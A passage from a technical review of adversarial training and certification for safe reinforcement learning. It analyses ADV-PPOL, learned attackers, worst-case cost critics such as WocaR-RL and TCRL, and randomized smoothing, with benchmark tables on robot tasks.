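With the defense, eleven of the twelve average costs are within the limit. The exception is Drone-Run under MR, where the average cost is 6.6, still a twelfth of the cost without the defense.

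These are large improvements, but some episodes were much worse than the average. On Drone-Run under MC the mean is 3.0 and the standard deviation is 6.5, and on Ant-Circle under MR they are 3.0 and 7.9, so some episodes in both cases must have gone well past 5. Violations nearly disappeared only on Car-Run.

The Car-Run rewards also suggest that, as expected from the speed example, the policy learned to drive near the speed limit when the readings are too low and to stay well below it otherwise. ADV-PPOL(MC) earned 553 under the MC attack, close to the 561 that an undefended car earns on accurate readings. On accurate readings, it earned 506.

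### Random noise as a control

To test whether any disturbance during training would suffice, Liu and colleagues trained a set of policies on random errors from the same ε-ball. These policies handled random errors well, with a cost under random noise of 1.0 on Car-Run and 2.1 on Car-Circle, compared with 16.7 and 29.6 for the undefended policy.

Against the cost-aware attackers they mostly failed:

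| Task | Random-trained, MC attack | Random-trained, MR attack |
|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 183.8 | 183.9 |
| Drone-Run | 0.04 | 33.3 |
| Ant-Run | 54.5 | 81.0 |
| Car-Circle | 70.9 | 95.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 12.9 | 23.3 |
| Ant-Circle | 35.7 | 54.5 |

The Car-Run result is the most striking, because the car speeds almost constantly, just as it does with no defense. The speed controller shows how this can happen. Suppose $\epsilon=0.2$ and $k=0.5$, and the controller may break the limit on 5 of its 200 steps. Random errors mostly cancel, so a target of 1.375 is low enough to stay within that allowance, and training on random errors does not push the target any lower. If an attacker then subtracts 0.2 from every reading, the car's speed rises to 1.575 and it breaks the limit on almost every step.

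On Car-Circle, training on noise even seems to have made the policy more vulnerable to attack. The cost rose from 39 to 71 under MC and from 5 to 104 under the maximum-action-difference attacker.

The cost of 0.04 on Drone-Run under the MC attacker probably isn't a success for random noise. The same policies had a cost of 33 under MR and 31 under adaptive MAD, so the MC attacker must have failed to find the damaging readings. It did change the drone's behavior, cutting the reward from 343 to 265, but the change was harmless.

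### Transfer to FOCOPS

ADV-PPOL's training loop can also be used with other constrained learners. Liu and colleagues repeated the training on the two car tasks with FOCOPS, the other on-policy learner in their experiments.

| Task | Attack | Undefended FOCOPS | Trained with MC | Trained with MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Circle | MC | 31.3 | 0.97 | 1.64 |
| Car-Circle | MR | 48.9 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
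| Car-Run | MC | 27.0 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Car-Run | MR | 25.1 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

Every defended cost is far below 5, so the benefit isn't limited to PPO-Lagrangian. But the drone tasks, where ADV-PPOL had its one failure, would have been a harder test than the car tasks. The paper leaves adversarial training for off-policy learners such as SAC-Lagrangian and CVPO to future work.

### The computing cost

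ADV-PPOL has to run its attacker while it collects data. The false reading determines the action, the action determines the next state, and the attacker can't begin its next search until that state is known. Every simulated step therefore includes a search of up to 200 gradient steps.

Car-Run training has 100 rounds of 40,000 steps, or 4 million searches. Ant-Circle has 800 rounds of 80,000 steps, or 64 million searches, which would take almost 13 billion gradient steps if each search used its full 200. Early stopping reduces that number, and the networks are small, with two hidden layers of at most 256 units. Even so, training one agent on four CPUs took from 4 hours for Car-Run to 7 days for Ant-Circle. It is unclear how much of that time is due to the attack, because Liu and colleagues don't break the times down by method and Ant-Circle needs so many rounds that it would be slow without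 any attacker.

They do say that the method could be too expensive for real-world use because it requires attacking the robot during data collection. On a physical robot, the expense would go beyond computing time, since the attacks are meant to make the robot leave its track or break its speed limit.

They also warn that adversarial training might become unstable on high-dimensional and complex problems. Their own results hint at instability, but more on Drone-Run than on Ant-Run, which has many more inputs. On Drone-Run, the clean reward of ADV-PPOL(MR) has a mean of 226 and a standard deviation of 74, while the undefended policy's standard deviation is under 3. On Ant-Run, the standard deviation for ADV-PPOL(MR) is only 12. This suggests that dimension is not the main problem.

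### Attackers that learn, and how to avoid training them

ADV-PPOL's attacker picks the worst reading for the current step, without planning for later ones. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning can choose an error that looks harmless now but sets up a collision ten steps later. Researchers studying reward-only robustness have used such attackers in a scheme called *alternating training with learned adversaries* (ATLA), which trains the attacker against a fixed policy, then the policy against the fixed attacker, and repeats.

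Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, say that alternating training needs twice the usual number of training steps, because the attacker and the policy each need their own episodes. It also suits only on-policy learners, because the attacker has to learn from episodes of the current policy, which changes constantly in an off-policy learner. Venkatesh and colleagues likewise call alternating training resource-intensive and possibly unstable.

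The 2024 paper by the same team gets around this by computing the attacker from the policy's own critic. It starts from a noise distribution $p(\tilde s\mid s)$ that describes which errors are plausible, and penalizes the attacker for straying from it. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the penalty, the best attacker has a closed form:

$$\nu(\tilde s\mid s)\ \propto\ p(\tilde s\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)}\big[Q_r(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

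False readings that lead to low reward become more likely. As $\alpha$ shrinks, the attack moves from near-ordinary noise toward the worst case. In practice the algorithm draws a handful of noisy readings from $p$, uses the critic to estimate how bad the resulting actions are, and favors the readings that lead to worse actions. This takes no extra time in the simulator, and it works inside the off-policy learner soft actor-critic (SAC). A second version mixes uniform noise with the single worst reading in the ε-ball.

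The 2025 paper gives a more general argument. If the attacker's reward is the negative of the policy's reward, then the attacker's value function is the negative of the policy's value under attack. A learner that already estimates the policy's value under attack therefore doesn't need to learn the attacker's value function. Nakanishi and colleagues call this *virtual alternative training* because the policy still faces an attacker that adapts to it, but without separate reinforcement learning for the attacker.

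The argument for long-sighted attackers uses an example of two bridges across a deep valley, one short and narrow, the other longer and wide. The short bridge is better in clear weather, but the wide one is wiser in fog. A policy will only learn this if training accounts for the later consequences of bad visibility. Making the policy less sensitive to each individual reading wouldn't change which bridge it chooses.

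All of these methods protect reward. The two papers by Nakanishi and colleagues and the Q-learning study don't include a cost limit. Liu and colleagues showed with their minimum-reward attacker that an attack can ruin reward while leaving cost near zero, so a policy trained against such attacks may have had little exposure to states near the safety boundary. Off-policy learning would also make adversarial training more efficient for constrained policies, but these experiments don't test whether those policies would stay within their cost limits.

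### Constrained versions with learned attackers

Most of the work that combines learned attackers with safety constraints is about driving. *Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, for example, describes training a policy alongside a learned model of an attacker that can perturb both the observations and how the environment responds.

Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, give the attacker a reward of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Their reasoning resembles the case for the MC attacker. A driving policy's reward also covers speed and comfort, so an attacker that only tries to lower this reward may just slow the car down. At each step, their attacker picks an acceleration that it has learned leads toward a crash. A gradient search then looks for a false observation, within the budget, that makes the car choose that acceleration.

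The IGCARL defense has two constraints, each with its own Lagrange multiplier. One limits the collision risk of the car's actions on accurate observations, as rated by the attacker's critic. The other limits how much the action may differ between accurate and false observations. ADV-PPOL instead limits the cost incurred under attack. IGCARL accounts for collisions under attack in the reward, subtracting 1 for each collision.

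The defense was tested on unprotected left turns in a traffic simulator, and the table gives the percentage completed without a collision. SAC-Lagrangian was trained without attacks. DARRL is an earlier defense whose training attacker also tries to cause collisions but plans only one step at a time.

| Budget ε | SAC-Lagrangian | DARRL | IGCARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100 | 98.5 | 100 |
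| 0.01 | 98.5 | 97.4 | 96.0 |
| 0.03 | 16.8 | 57.3 | 74.5 |
| 0.05 | 4.8 | 68.2 | 87.2 |

The first column is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that a safety constraint does little against a strong attack if training never included such an attack. IGCARL does much better at the two larger budgets, but it still crashes in a quarter of turns at a budget of 0.03. The test also favors IGCARL somewhat, because it uses the kind of attacker that IGCARL trained with.

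In the last two rows, both defenses do better at a budget of 0.05 than at 0.03. This is odd because any false observation allowed at 0.03 is also allowed at 0.05, so a perfect attacker would do at least as much damage with the larger budget. Fan, Wei and colleagues list the budget among their training settings, so the rows may describe different policies. If they describe the same policies, the attacker at 0.05 was not as strong as it could have been. With learned attackers, as with attackers built from critics, a low collision rate may mean a good defense or a poorly trained attack.

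*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, questions whether training should attack at every step. It argues that dangerous moments in traffic are rare and that constant attacks teach a car to be cautious everywhere. Its attacker can strike only a limited number of times per episode and has to learn when. This leaves few attacked steps to learn from, so the car keeps accurate and attacked experience in separate buffers and draws from both. ADV-PPOL has no such buffers and never trains on accurate readings again once its budget has risen. With the default traffic and budget, the collision rate was 3.67%, 46.1% lower than the baselines'. But the car's only constraint is on how much its actions may change under attack. It has no cost limit, and a collision is again a deduction from the reward.

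There is less evidence outside traffic simulators. Amiri's *Robust Adversarial Training for Sequential Decision Making in Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* combines a safety constraint with worst-case training in one Lagrangian problem, and tests the method on lane-keeping and on voltage control in a power grid. Under the strongest attacks, the method had over 80% fewer safety violations than the baselines. Xu and colleagues also keep an explicit cost constraint, but estimate the worst-case cost without building an attacker.

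## Does safety against the strongest attacker guarantee safety against all?

ADV-PPOL trains against one attacker at a time, although its constraint is supposed to hold for every attacker within the perturbation budget. Liu and colleagues argue that one is enough, provided it is the true maximum-cost (MC) attacker:

$$V_c^{\pi\circ\nu_{\mathrm{MC}}}\le\kappa\quad\Longrightarrow\quad V_c^{\pi\circ\nu}\le\kappa\ \text{ for every }\nu\text{ with }\nu(s)\in B_\epsilon(s).$$

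Safety against the strongest attacker guarantees safety against all attackers almost by definition. The claims that need proof are that one attacker can be the worst in every state at once and that its cost can be computed.

### Computing the worst-case cost

The proof uses a *Bellman operator*, a rule that turns one estimate of future cost into a better one. Given an estimate $V(s')$ for each possible next state, the operator lets the attacker choose the worst reading for the current step:

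$$(\mathcal{T}V)(s)=\max_{\tilde s\in B_\epsilon(s)}\ \sum_a\pi(a\mid\tilde s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[c+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

Suppose two people start from different estimates, $U$ and $V$, and both apply this rule. For any one false reading, the immediate cost $c$ is the same in both calculations and cancels. What remains is $\gamma$ times an average of the differences between $U$ and $V$, and an average can't exceed the largest difference. Taking the maximum over false readings doesn't widen the gap either. So

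$$\|\mathcal{T}U-\mathcal{T}V\|_\infty\le\gamma\,\|U-V\|_\infty,$$

which makes the operator a *contraction*: repeating it brings all estimates together at a single fixed point $V^*$. With $\gamma=0.995$, the value in Liu and colleagues' experiments, each round shrinks the gap by only half a percent, and a hundredfold reduction takes about 920 rounds.

The fixed point $V^*$ is an upper bound on the cost any attacker can cause. Start the iteration from the cost of an arbitrary attacker $\nu$, $V_c^{\pi\circ\nu}$. The first round can't lower this estimate, because it replaces $\nu$'s reading with the worst one. Later rounds can't lower it either, because a higher estimate going in gives a higher estimate coming out. The estimates converge to $V^*$ without ever decreasing, so $V_c^{\pi\circ\nu}\le V^*$ in every state. The true MC attacker always picks the maximizing reading, so it reaches $V^*$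 exactly. An attacker gains nothing from memory if the policy has none. Zhang and colleagues proved the same contraction in 2020 for attackers that minimize reward.

The guarantee is for one fixed policy, one value of $\epsilon$ and the expected discounted cost.

### What MR training guarantees

For the maximum-reward (MR) attacker, Liu and colleagues make a weaker claim. If a policy stays within the cost limit under the true MR attacker, then no attack within the budget can make it tempting, meaning that it earns more reward than the best safe policy $\pi^*$. The argument is short. Under the MR attack the policy is still safe, so it earns at most as much as $\pi^*$. Every other attack gives it less reward than the MR attack does, or the same amount, so

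$$V_r^{\pi\circ\nu}\le V_r^{\pi\circ\nu_{\mathrm{MR}}}\le V_r^{\pi^*}.$$

But a policy that isn't tempting can still be unsafe. For example, a car that drives slowly outside the boundary earns little reward and violates the constraint at every step. MR training therefore rules out attacks that cause unsafe behavior with unusually high reward, but not those that cause unsafe behavior with low reward.

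### Where the practical attacker falls short

The theorem needs an attacker that accounts for its own future attacks. The practical attacker uses a critic that assumes the attack stops after the current step:

$$\text{needed: }\ \arg\max_{\tilde s}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)}\big[Q_c^{\pi\circ\nu_{\mathrm{MC}}}(s,a)\big],\qquad
\text{used: }\ \arg\max_{\tilde s}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)}\big[Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

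Liu and colleagues' appendix starts with the attacker that maximizes $Q_c^\pi$, but a few lines later it states that this attacker, by definition, maximizes the cost under continued attack. That step is valid only for the other attacker, which is the one the theorem requires.

A two-step example with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\kappa=5$ shows what can go wrong. At the first step, the attacker has two useful false readings. Reading A makes a car clip a curb, for a cost of 1, and the car is safe afterwards. Reading B makes the car turn into a narrow lane, which adds no cost if the next reading is accurate, but a second false reading there causes a crash with a cost of 10.

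| First false reading | Cost now | Next cost, accurate reading | Next cost, false reading | Practical attacker's score | True worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (curb) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B (lane) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 9 |

The practical attacker picks A and causes a cost of 1, so the policy passes the test. The true worst case is $0+0.9\times10=9$, well over the limit. The practical attacker would have found the crash if it had reached the lane, but its critic did not estimate a higher cost for going there. Training against this attacker would teach the car to avoid the curb and leave the lane as dangerous as before.

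With an exact critic, the practical attacker is guaranteed to cause at least as much cost as no attack. Starting from an attacker that does nothing, it in effect completes one round of *policy iteration*, a standard method that alternates between evaluating a strategy and improving it. A second round would train a new critic on the attacked policy and use it to choose readings. In the example, this critic would score reading B at 9, and the attacker would switch to it. With learned critics, the second round is harder because it requires experience of being attacked in the lane, and the first attacker never sends the car there. The direct estimate of worst-case cost by Xu and colleagues is meant to avoid this problem.

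### The guarantee against the measured costs

The MR attacker did more damage than the practical MC attacker to several undefended policies. Liu and colleagues also tested both attackers on both kinds of ADV-PPOL policy, so we can check whether this still happens after adversarial training. The table gives the mean cost per episode and the standard deviation. The cost limit is 5.

| Task | MC-trained, MC attack | MC-trained, MR attack | MR-trained, MC attack | MR-trained, MR attack |
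|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.0 ± 0.1 | 0.0 ± 0.1 | 0.0 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.2 |
| Drone-Run | 3.0 ± 6.5 | 13.5 ± 13.8 | 3.6 ± 7.4 | 6.6 ± 8.8 |
| Ant-Run | 2.2 ± 1.6 | 5.3 ± 3.1 | 1.0 ± 1.1 | 1.6 ± 1.4 |
| Car-Circle | 1.4 ± 3.5 | 9.0 ± 7.5 | 2.2 ± 5.7 | 1.7 ± 2.5 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.9 ± 2.7 | 11.2 ± 22.1 | 6.8 ± 9.6 | 2.4 ± 5.2 |
| Ant-Circle | 1.9 ± 5.3 | 9.0 ± 17.3 | 5.7 ± 10.1 | 3.0 ± 7.9 |

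Every MC-trained policy passes the MC test on average, but the MR attack pushes it over the limit on five of the six tasks. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns the true MC attacker, but it shows that the practical attacker is not an adequate substitute for the true one.

The standard deviations are large, and on Drone-Circle the deviation is twice the mean. Costs can't be negative, so most episodes there must have had low costs and a few very high ones. Each average comes from 250 episodes, so gaps of 7 to 10 are unlikely to be due to chance. But each method was trained only five times per task, which is too few to predict how another trained policy would perform.

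The theorem also concerns discounted cost, whereas the table counts every violation in full. On Drone-Run, the MC-trained policies still exceed the limit after discounting, because the last of the 100 steps has a weight of 0.61 and a cost of 13.5 is therefore at least 8.2. On the Circle tasks, the last of the 300 steps has a weight of only 0.22, so the discounted cost under the MR attack could be as low as 2.0 to 2.5, which is within the limit. But the MR attack causes more discounted cost than the MC attack on all three Circle tasks, no matter when in the episode the violations happened. Discounting could reverse the order of the two attacks only on Ant-Run.

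MR training has the weaker theoretical guarantee, but its policies exceed the limit under at least one of the two attacks on only three tasks, compared with five for the MC-trained policies. On Drone-Circle, the MC attack lowers the MR-trained policy's reward from 358 to 289 and raises its cost to 6.8, a failure that the MR guarantee does not rule out. A plausible reason for the better overall result is that the reward critic is more accurate, which gave the MR-trained policies a stronger opponent in training.

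Stronger attackers than either of these probably exist. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained a network to attack a fixed policy over whole episodes and compared it with an attack that follows a critic's gradient. Both attacks aimed to lower reward. On a version of Ant from another simulator, the critic-based attack cut an undefended policy's reward from 5,687 to 4,934, while the learned attacker cut it to −872, which means the robot moved backwards. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the critic-based attack failed to lower the reward of a policy trained to respond smoothly, which earned 4,487 without an attack and 4,875 under this one. The learned attacker cut that policy's reward to 2,908.

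Training against the weaker, critic-based attack helped little. On Hopper and Walker2d, policies trained this way earned 291 and 733 under the most damaging attack in the study, less than the undefended policies' 636 and 1,086. These experiments have no cost limit, and the critic-based attack isn't identical to MC, but they show how much a critic-based test can overstate a policy's robustness.

### When no policy is safe

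The guarantee applies to any policy that passes the test, but such a policy may not exist. Suppose a car is too close to an obstacle to stop and has to swerve left or right. The obstacle is equally likely to be slightly left or slightly right of center, and a collision costs 20. If $\epsilon$ is large enough, the attacker can report the obstacle as exactly in the center in both cases. Whatever the car does with that reading, it hits the obstacle half the time, for an expected cost of 10. If the limit on expected cost is 5, no policy is safe. With a slightly smaller $\epsilon$, the two cases would produce different readings, and a perfectly safe policy would exist.

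*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) proves a general version for systems that approve or refuse actions on the basis of observations. Let one action be safe in state $x$ and unsafe in $x'$. Write $\alpha$ for the risk of wrongly approving it in $x'$, $\beta$ for the chance of failing to approve it in $x$, and $\delta$ for how well observations can distinguish the two states, from 0 to 1. Then

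$$\alpha+\beta+\delta\ge1.$$

If the states look identical, a system with a 5% risk limit has to refuse the useful action at least 95% of the time. More observations can separate the two states when the noise is ordinary and random, but an attacker who keeps sending the same false reading in both states can hold $\delta$ at zero.

Unlike the car in front of the obstacle, a robot in the benchmark tasks can avoid breaking any rule by hardly moving. In some of Liu and colleagues' failed training runs on Drone-Run and Ant-Circle, the robots earned less than 1 point of reward and had zero cost under every attack. A safe policy therefore exists on those tasks, but how much reward a safe policy can earn is an open question. Where no safe policy exists, Lagrangian training has no solution, and the penalty weight keeps rising.

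### Memory and beliefs about the true state

So far the policy has reacted only to its latest reading. That may be too restrictive, because someone who knows that a single reading can be false would compare it with earlier ones. The speed controller, for example, chooses every acceleration, so if it starts from rest it can add them up to get its true speed without the speedometer. A constant false reading would then have no effect. On a real car, wheel slip and hills would make this estimate drift, but it would still expose a large bias.

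Zhang and colleagues give the formal reason, which is that a defender facing a fixed attacker is in a *partially observable* Markov decision process. The true state is hidden, and the best action generally depends on the history of readings and actions. In their small grid world with traps, the best ordinary policy repeatedly walked into a trap under attack. This policy used exact tables rather than a neural network, so approximation errors did not cause its weakness. A policy with eight memory states removed almost all of the attack's effect.

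Memory also helped on the four robot tasks when the policy trained against a learned attacker. On Walker2d, the reward under the most damaging attack was 3,219 with memory and 2,213 without. Memory without adversarial training did little. On Ant, a policy trained this way still fell to a reward of −513.

Another approach is to keep an explicit set of possible true states. The method Venkatesh and colleagues tested keeps only the states within $\epsilon$ of the current reading, then works out where the latest action could have led from each of them. The true state always stays in the set if the model of the environment is right, but the set may not shrink much. For example, if a speed controller's starting speed is unknown and its reading stays at 1.3, a true speed of 1.5 can't be distinguished from any other steady speed between 1.1 and 1.5. In a tabular grid world, the set rarely narrowed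 to one state, and the agent was too cautious when nobody attacked it.

Learning values with this worst-case rule is also no longer guaranteed to converge. Venkatesh and colleagues point out that the update, unlike the operator for a fixed policy, is not a contraction in general, so it may have no fixed point. Zhang and colleagues found a related problem. Under the strongest attacker, there may be no memoryless policy that is best in every state, because protecting one state can expose another.

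Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, argue that always assuming the worst sacrifices too much performance in normal conditions. Their agent instead forms a probabilistic belief about the true state behind an observation, taking into account that an attacker chose the observation. Training penalizes the gap between the value the agent would expect if the observation were true and the value it expects under that belief. The method does not aim for a worst-case guarantee, and it protects reward without limiting cost.

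### Certification

Running an attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case cost, but a guarantee needs an upper bound. Liu and colleagues prove one based on how smoothly the policy responds to its input. *Randomized smoothing* gets upper bounds by adding noise.

The technique comes from image classification. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the basic version, by Cohen and colleagues, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and returns the class that the network predicts most often. If that class wins by a clear margin, an attacker can't change the result without moving the input beyond a known distance, called the *certified radius*. This works because a small change to the input shifts the distribution of noisy inputs only slightly, so the new distribution mostly overlaps the old one.

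For a policy, the noise goes into every reading of an episode. An attacker who adapts to what happens might seem to break the argument. According to Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Kumar and colleagues showed in 2021 that such an attacker gains nothing over one who spends the whole budget on a single number in the first step. Suppose a noisy policy stays within its cost limit in a fraction $p$ of episodes. If the attacker's changes over the whole episode have a total Euclidean length of at most $R$, the fraction under attack is at least

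$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-R/\sigma\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $p=0.99$ and $R=\sigma$, at least 91% of episodes stay within the limit.

The difficulty is that $R$ is large. On Car-Run the attacker may shift each of at least 7 numbers by 0.05 in all 200 steps, so $R$ is at least $0.05\sqrt{1400}\approx1.87$. Keeping the 91% guarantee would require noise with a standard deviation of at least 1.87, which is more than the speed limit, and the car could hardly drive with speed readings that noisy. With $\sigma=0.1$, the formula gives practically no guarantee.

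*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) certifies policies that steer several agents to their goals, but even modest noise of 0.1 cut the success rate to about 65% when there was no attack. The paper therefore recommends running the policy without the noise, though it notes that the certificate then no longer applies to the policy in use.

Li and colleagues certify a lower bound on a risk-averse measure of reward, which penalizes variation between episodes. They found that some risk aversion in training raises the certified bound and that too much lowers it, because the policy becomes overly cautious. Their certificate doesn't cover a cost limit, but in principle it could. If the reward is set to minus the cost, a lower bound on reward becomes an upper bound on expected cost, though the large $R$ would remain a problem.

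Control theory offers guarantees without added noise. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, compute the starting states from which a fixed controller cannot enter a failure state within a given time, as long as perception errors stay within a known bound. This is stricter than a cost limit because it allows no violations. The method, which they apply to a taxiing aircraft and a small rover, requires a model of how the vehicle moves. They note that one established alternative, which builds a safety margin for measurement errors into the controller, may have no solution when the error bound is too large.

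*Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) keeps the system safe at each moment with probability at least $1-\delta$. This implies a limit on expected total cost. With $\delta=0.025$ and a cost of 1 per violation, the expected cost over 200 steps is at most 5. However, the uncertainty comes from a state estimator with a known error model, which an attacker need not follow.

Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, ask how wrong the sensors can be before a policy's value falls below a chosen threshold. Allowing more error can only lower the worst-case value, so their algorithm finds this limit by repeatedly halving an interval. If the reward is the negative of the cost and the threshold is $-\kappa$, the limit would be the largest sensor error at which a constrained policy stays safe. The method needs a complete model with a finite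 number of states, and they report that it works with tens of thousands of states. The Ant would have 8.6 billion states even if each of its 33 body readings were split into only two ranges.

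## Can worst-case cost be learned without running an attacker?

The practical MC attacker missed the narrow lane because its critic estimated cost as if every later reading would be accurate. One remedy is to build the attack into the critic's training. An ordinary cost critic learns from the target $c+\gamma Q_c(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the policy's next action. A *worst-case cost critic* replaces $a'$ with the highest-cost action that any permitted false reading could make the policy take in $s'$.

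A worst-case critic assigns the turn into the lane its true worst-case cost of 9. Because this exceeds the limit of 5, training would steer the car away from the lane without an attacker ever driving it there. But the critic still has to learn that the crashing action is costly, which it can do from stored steps in which the car took that action, perhaps through random variation in its behavior. Without such steps, its estimate is unreliable.

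### Origins in reward-only training

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, introduced this kind of critic for ordinary reinforcement learning, where the attacker wants to lower reward. Their method, WocaR-RL, trains an extra critic $\underline Q$ on the target

$$r+\gamma\min_{a'\in\Omega(s',\pi)}\underline Q(s',a'),\qquad \Omega(s,\pi)=\{\pi(\tilde s):\tilde s\in B_\epsilon(s)\}.$$

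The set $\Omega(s,\pi)$ contains every action that some reading in the ε-ball could trigger, where $\pi(\tilde s)$ is the policy's average action. The target takes a minimum because the attacker tries to minimize reward. Liang and colleagues prove that the update is a contraction whose fixed point is the policy's worst-case reward. The policy then trains on a weighted sum of its usual objective and this worst-case value.

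The critic learns from episodes without attacks, which saves a lot of simulation. On Walker2d, WocaR-RL earned a reward of 2,722 under the strongest attack in the study after 2 million training steps. The best competing method, a form of alternating training, earned 2,248 after 5 million. The robot trained with that method learned to hop on one leg, while the WocaR-RL robot lowered its body. Liang and colleagues think the hopping may be a sign of overfitting to the training attacker.

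Nakanishi and colleagues point out that WocaR-RL's results for off-policy learners cover only discrete actions, such as button presses in a video game. The robots in the constrained benchmarks have continuous actions.

To enforce a cost limit, the critic's estimates must also be on the same scale as the true cost. Liang and colleagues found that their critic's estimates followed the trend of the reward under attack but on a different scale, because their training normalizes rewards. This does little harm when the estimates are used only to rank actions, but a constraint compares them with a fixed number. If the estimates were half the true cost, a limit of 5 would allow a true cost of 10.

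### Bounding the set of actions

$\Omega$ is easy to calculate for the speed controller. The controller's acceleration is $0.5\,(1.4-\tilde v)$ when $k=0.5$, so a reading error of up to 0.2 changes the acceleration by up to 0.1 in either direction. A neural network has no such simple formula, and checking every reading in the ball is impossible.

*Convex relaxation* gives an outer bound instead. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, starts with the range of each input and calculates a range for each unit, layer by layer, until it reaches the output. The output range contains every action that a permitted reading could trigger, but usually also some actions that no permitted reading could trigger.

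Suppose a network implements the speed controller with two hidden units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, that both pass on the speed reading:

$$a=0.7+0.5\,h_1-h_2.$$

Since $h_1=h_2=\tilde v$, this is the same controller as before. Interval propagation ignores that the two units share an input. It allows $h_1$ to be 0.2 too high while $h_2$ is 0.2 too low, so it gives a bound of $0.1+0.2=0.3$ on the change in acceleration, three times the true maximum. Tighter relaxations track the shared input and would give the exact answer here, though not for networks in general.

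Bounding each action coordinate separately makes the bound even looser. A car might reach its highest wheel speed under one false reading and steer hardest under another. The bound also includes doing both at once, even if no single reading causes that combination.

Liang and colleagues say they used a relatively tight relaxation for this step. But elsewhere in their appendix, they say they computed the policy's bounds with projected gradient descent, which searches for extreme actions and can miss some. Such a search gives an inner bound, so the critic could be too optimistic.

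### TCRL's worst-case cost constraint

Xu and colleagues adapt the idea to constrained policies in TCRL. Their operator takes the costliest action in the set:

$$(\Gamma Q)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'\in\Omega(s',\pi)}Q(s',a')\Big].$$

The worst-case cost of a state is then the highest value of $Q(s,a)$ over the actions in $\Omega(s,\pi)$. PPO-Lagrangian must keep this value, rather than the ordinary expected cost, at or below the limit.

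TCRL is designed for perturbations that are linked over time, but its critic does not model the link. The set $\Omega$ uses the same ε-ball at every step, regardless of earlier perturbations. An exact critic would therefore account for any time-linked attack that stays inside the ball, though it would somewhat overestimate the cost under it. It would not account for drift beyond $\epsilon$.

It is also unclear whether TCRL trains without attacks. Xu and colleagues write that the policy learns from episodes under attack, but their pseudocode runs the policy and contains no attacker.

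### The minimum in the training target

The operator takes a maximum, but the formula for the critic's training target takes a minimum:

$$c+\gamma\min_{a'\in\Omega(s',\pi)}Q(s',a').$$

Taken literally, this minimum would train the critic to expect an attacker who always helps. In the lane, the target for turning in would be $0+0.9\times0=0$. The policy's normal action is in $\Omega$, so the minimum can never exceed the cost without an attack. The contraction proof doesn't reveal the error, because the version with the minimum also converges, but to the wrong value.

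The appendix has the same problem. Its proof uses a minimum throughout, has a reward where the cost should be, and follows the proof by Liang and colleagues almost line by line. The appendix also states that an overly large action set gives a lower bound on the worst-case cost. That is correct for a minimum over rewards, but for a maximum over costs, such a set gives an upper bound. The short version that Xu and colleagues published at AAMAS 2026 contains the same mismatched formulas.

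The minimum is probably left over from the reward version, and the experiments may well have used a maximum. The pseudocode specifies only the "worst action", so confirming this would require checking the code that produced the results.

### Two constraints on reward

TCRL adds two constraints unrelated to safety cost. Xu and colleagues argue that an attacker can study past rewards, model the reward function and plan perturbations that reduce reward more and more over time. The constraints are meant to disrupt this.

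The first limits *autocorrelation*, the correlation between the current reward and earlier ones. Training averages the absolute correlations over a window of recent steps and keeps the average below a threshold. The second divides the range of rewards into $N$ bins and calculates the fraction $p_i$ of recent rewards in each bin. The entropy of these fractions measures how spread out the rewards are, and the constraint limits how much it changes from one step to the next:

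$$H_t=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i\log p_i,\qquad |H_t-H_{t-1}|\le\epsilon_{\mathrm{ent}}.$$

The argument for these constraints is weak. None of the attackers in the experiments uses past rewards. The time-linked attacker uses the critics' predictions of reward and cost to pick the action in $\Omega$ with the worst combination of the two. A finished policy also doesn't need a reward signal to run, so a real attacker may have no reward record to study.

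The second constraint also fails to make rewards unpredictable. If a car drives at constant speed and earns the same reward at every step, all its recent rewards fall into one bin. The entropy then stays at zero, which satisfies the constraint even though the next reward is easy to predict.

The autocorrelation constraint has a different drawback, because rewards are often correlated for physical reasons. With $k=0.5$ and independent random reading errors, the speed controller carries half of any deviation over to the next step. Consecutive speeds then have a correlation of 0.5, and so do consecutive rewards if reward is proportional to speed. Lowering this correlation would make the car's motion jerkier, even without an attack.

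### Ablation results

Xu and colleagues tested the two parts by removing one at a time. The table gives reward and cost under their time-linked attacker. Ball is another robot from the same benchmark suite.

| Task | Full TCRL: reward, cost | No worst-case cost constraint: reward, cost | No reward constraints: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 709, 3.8 | 699, 17.5 | 588, 0.0 |
| Ball-Run | 1,155, 1.6 | 1,169, 27.6 | 1,066, 2.7 |
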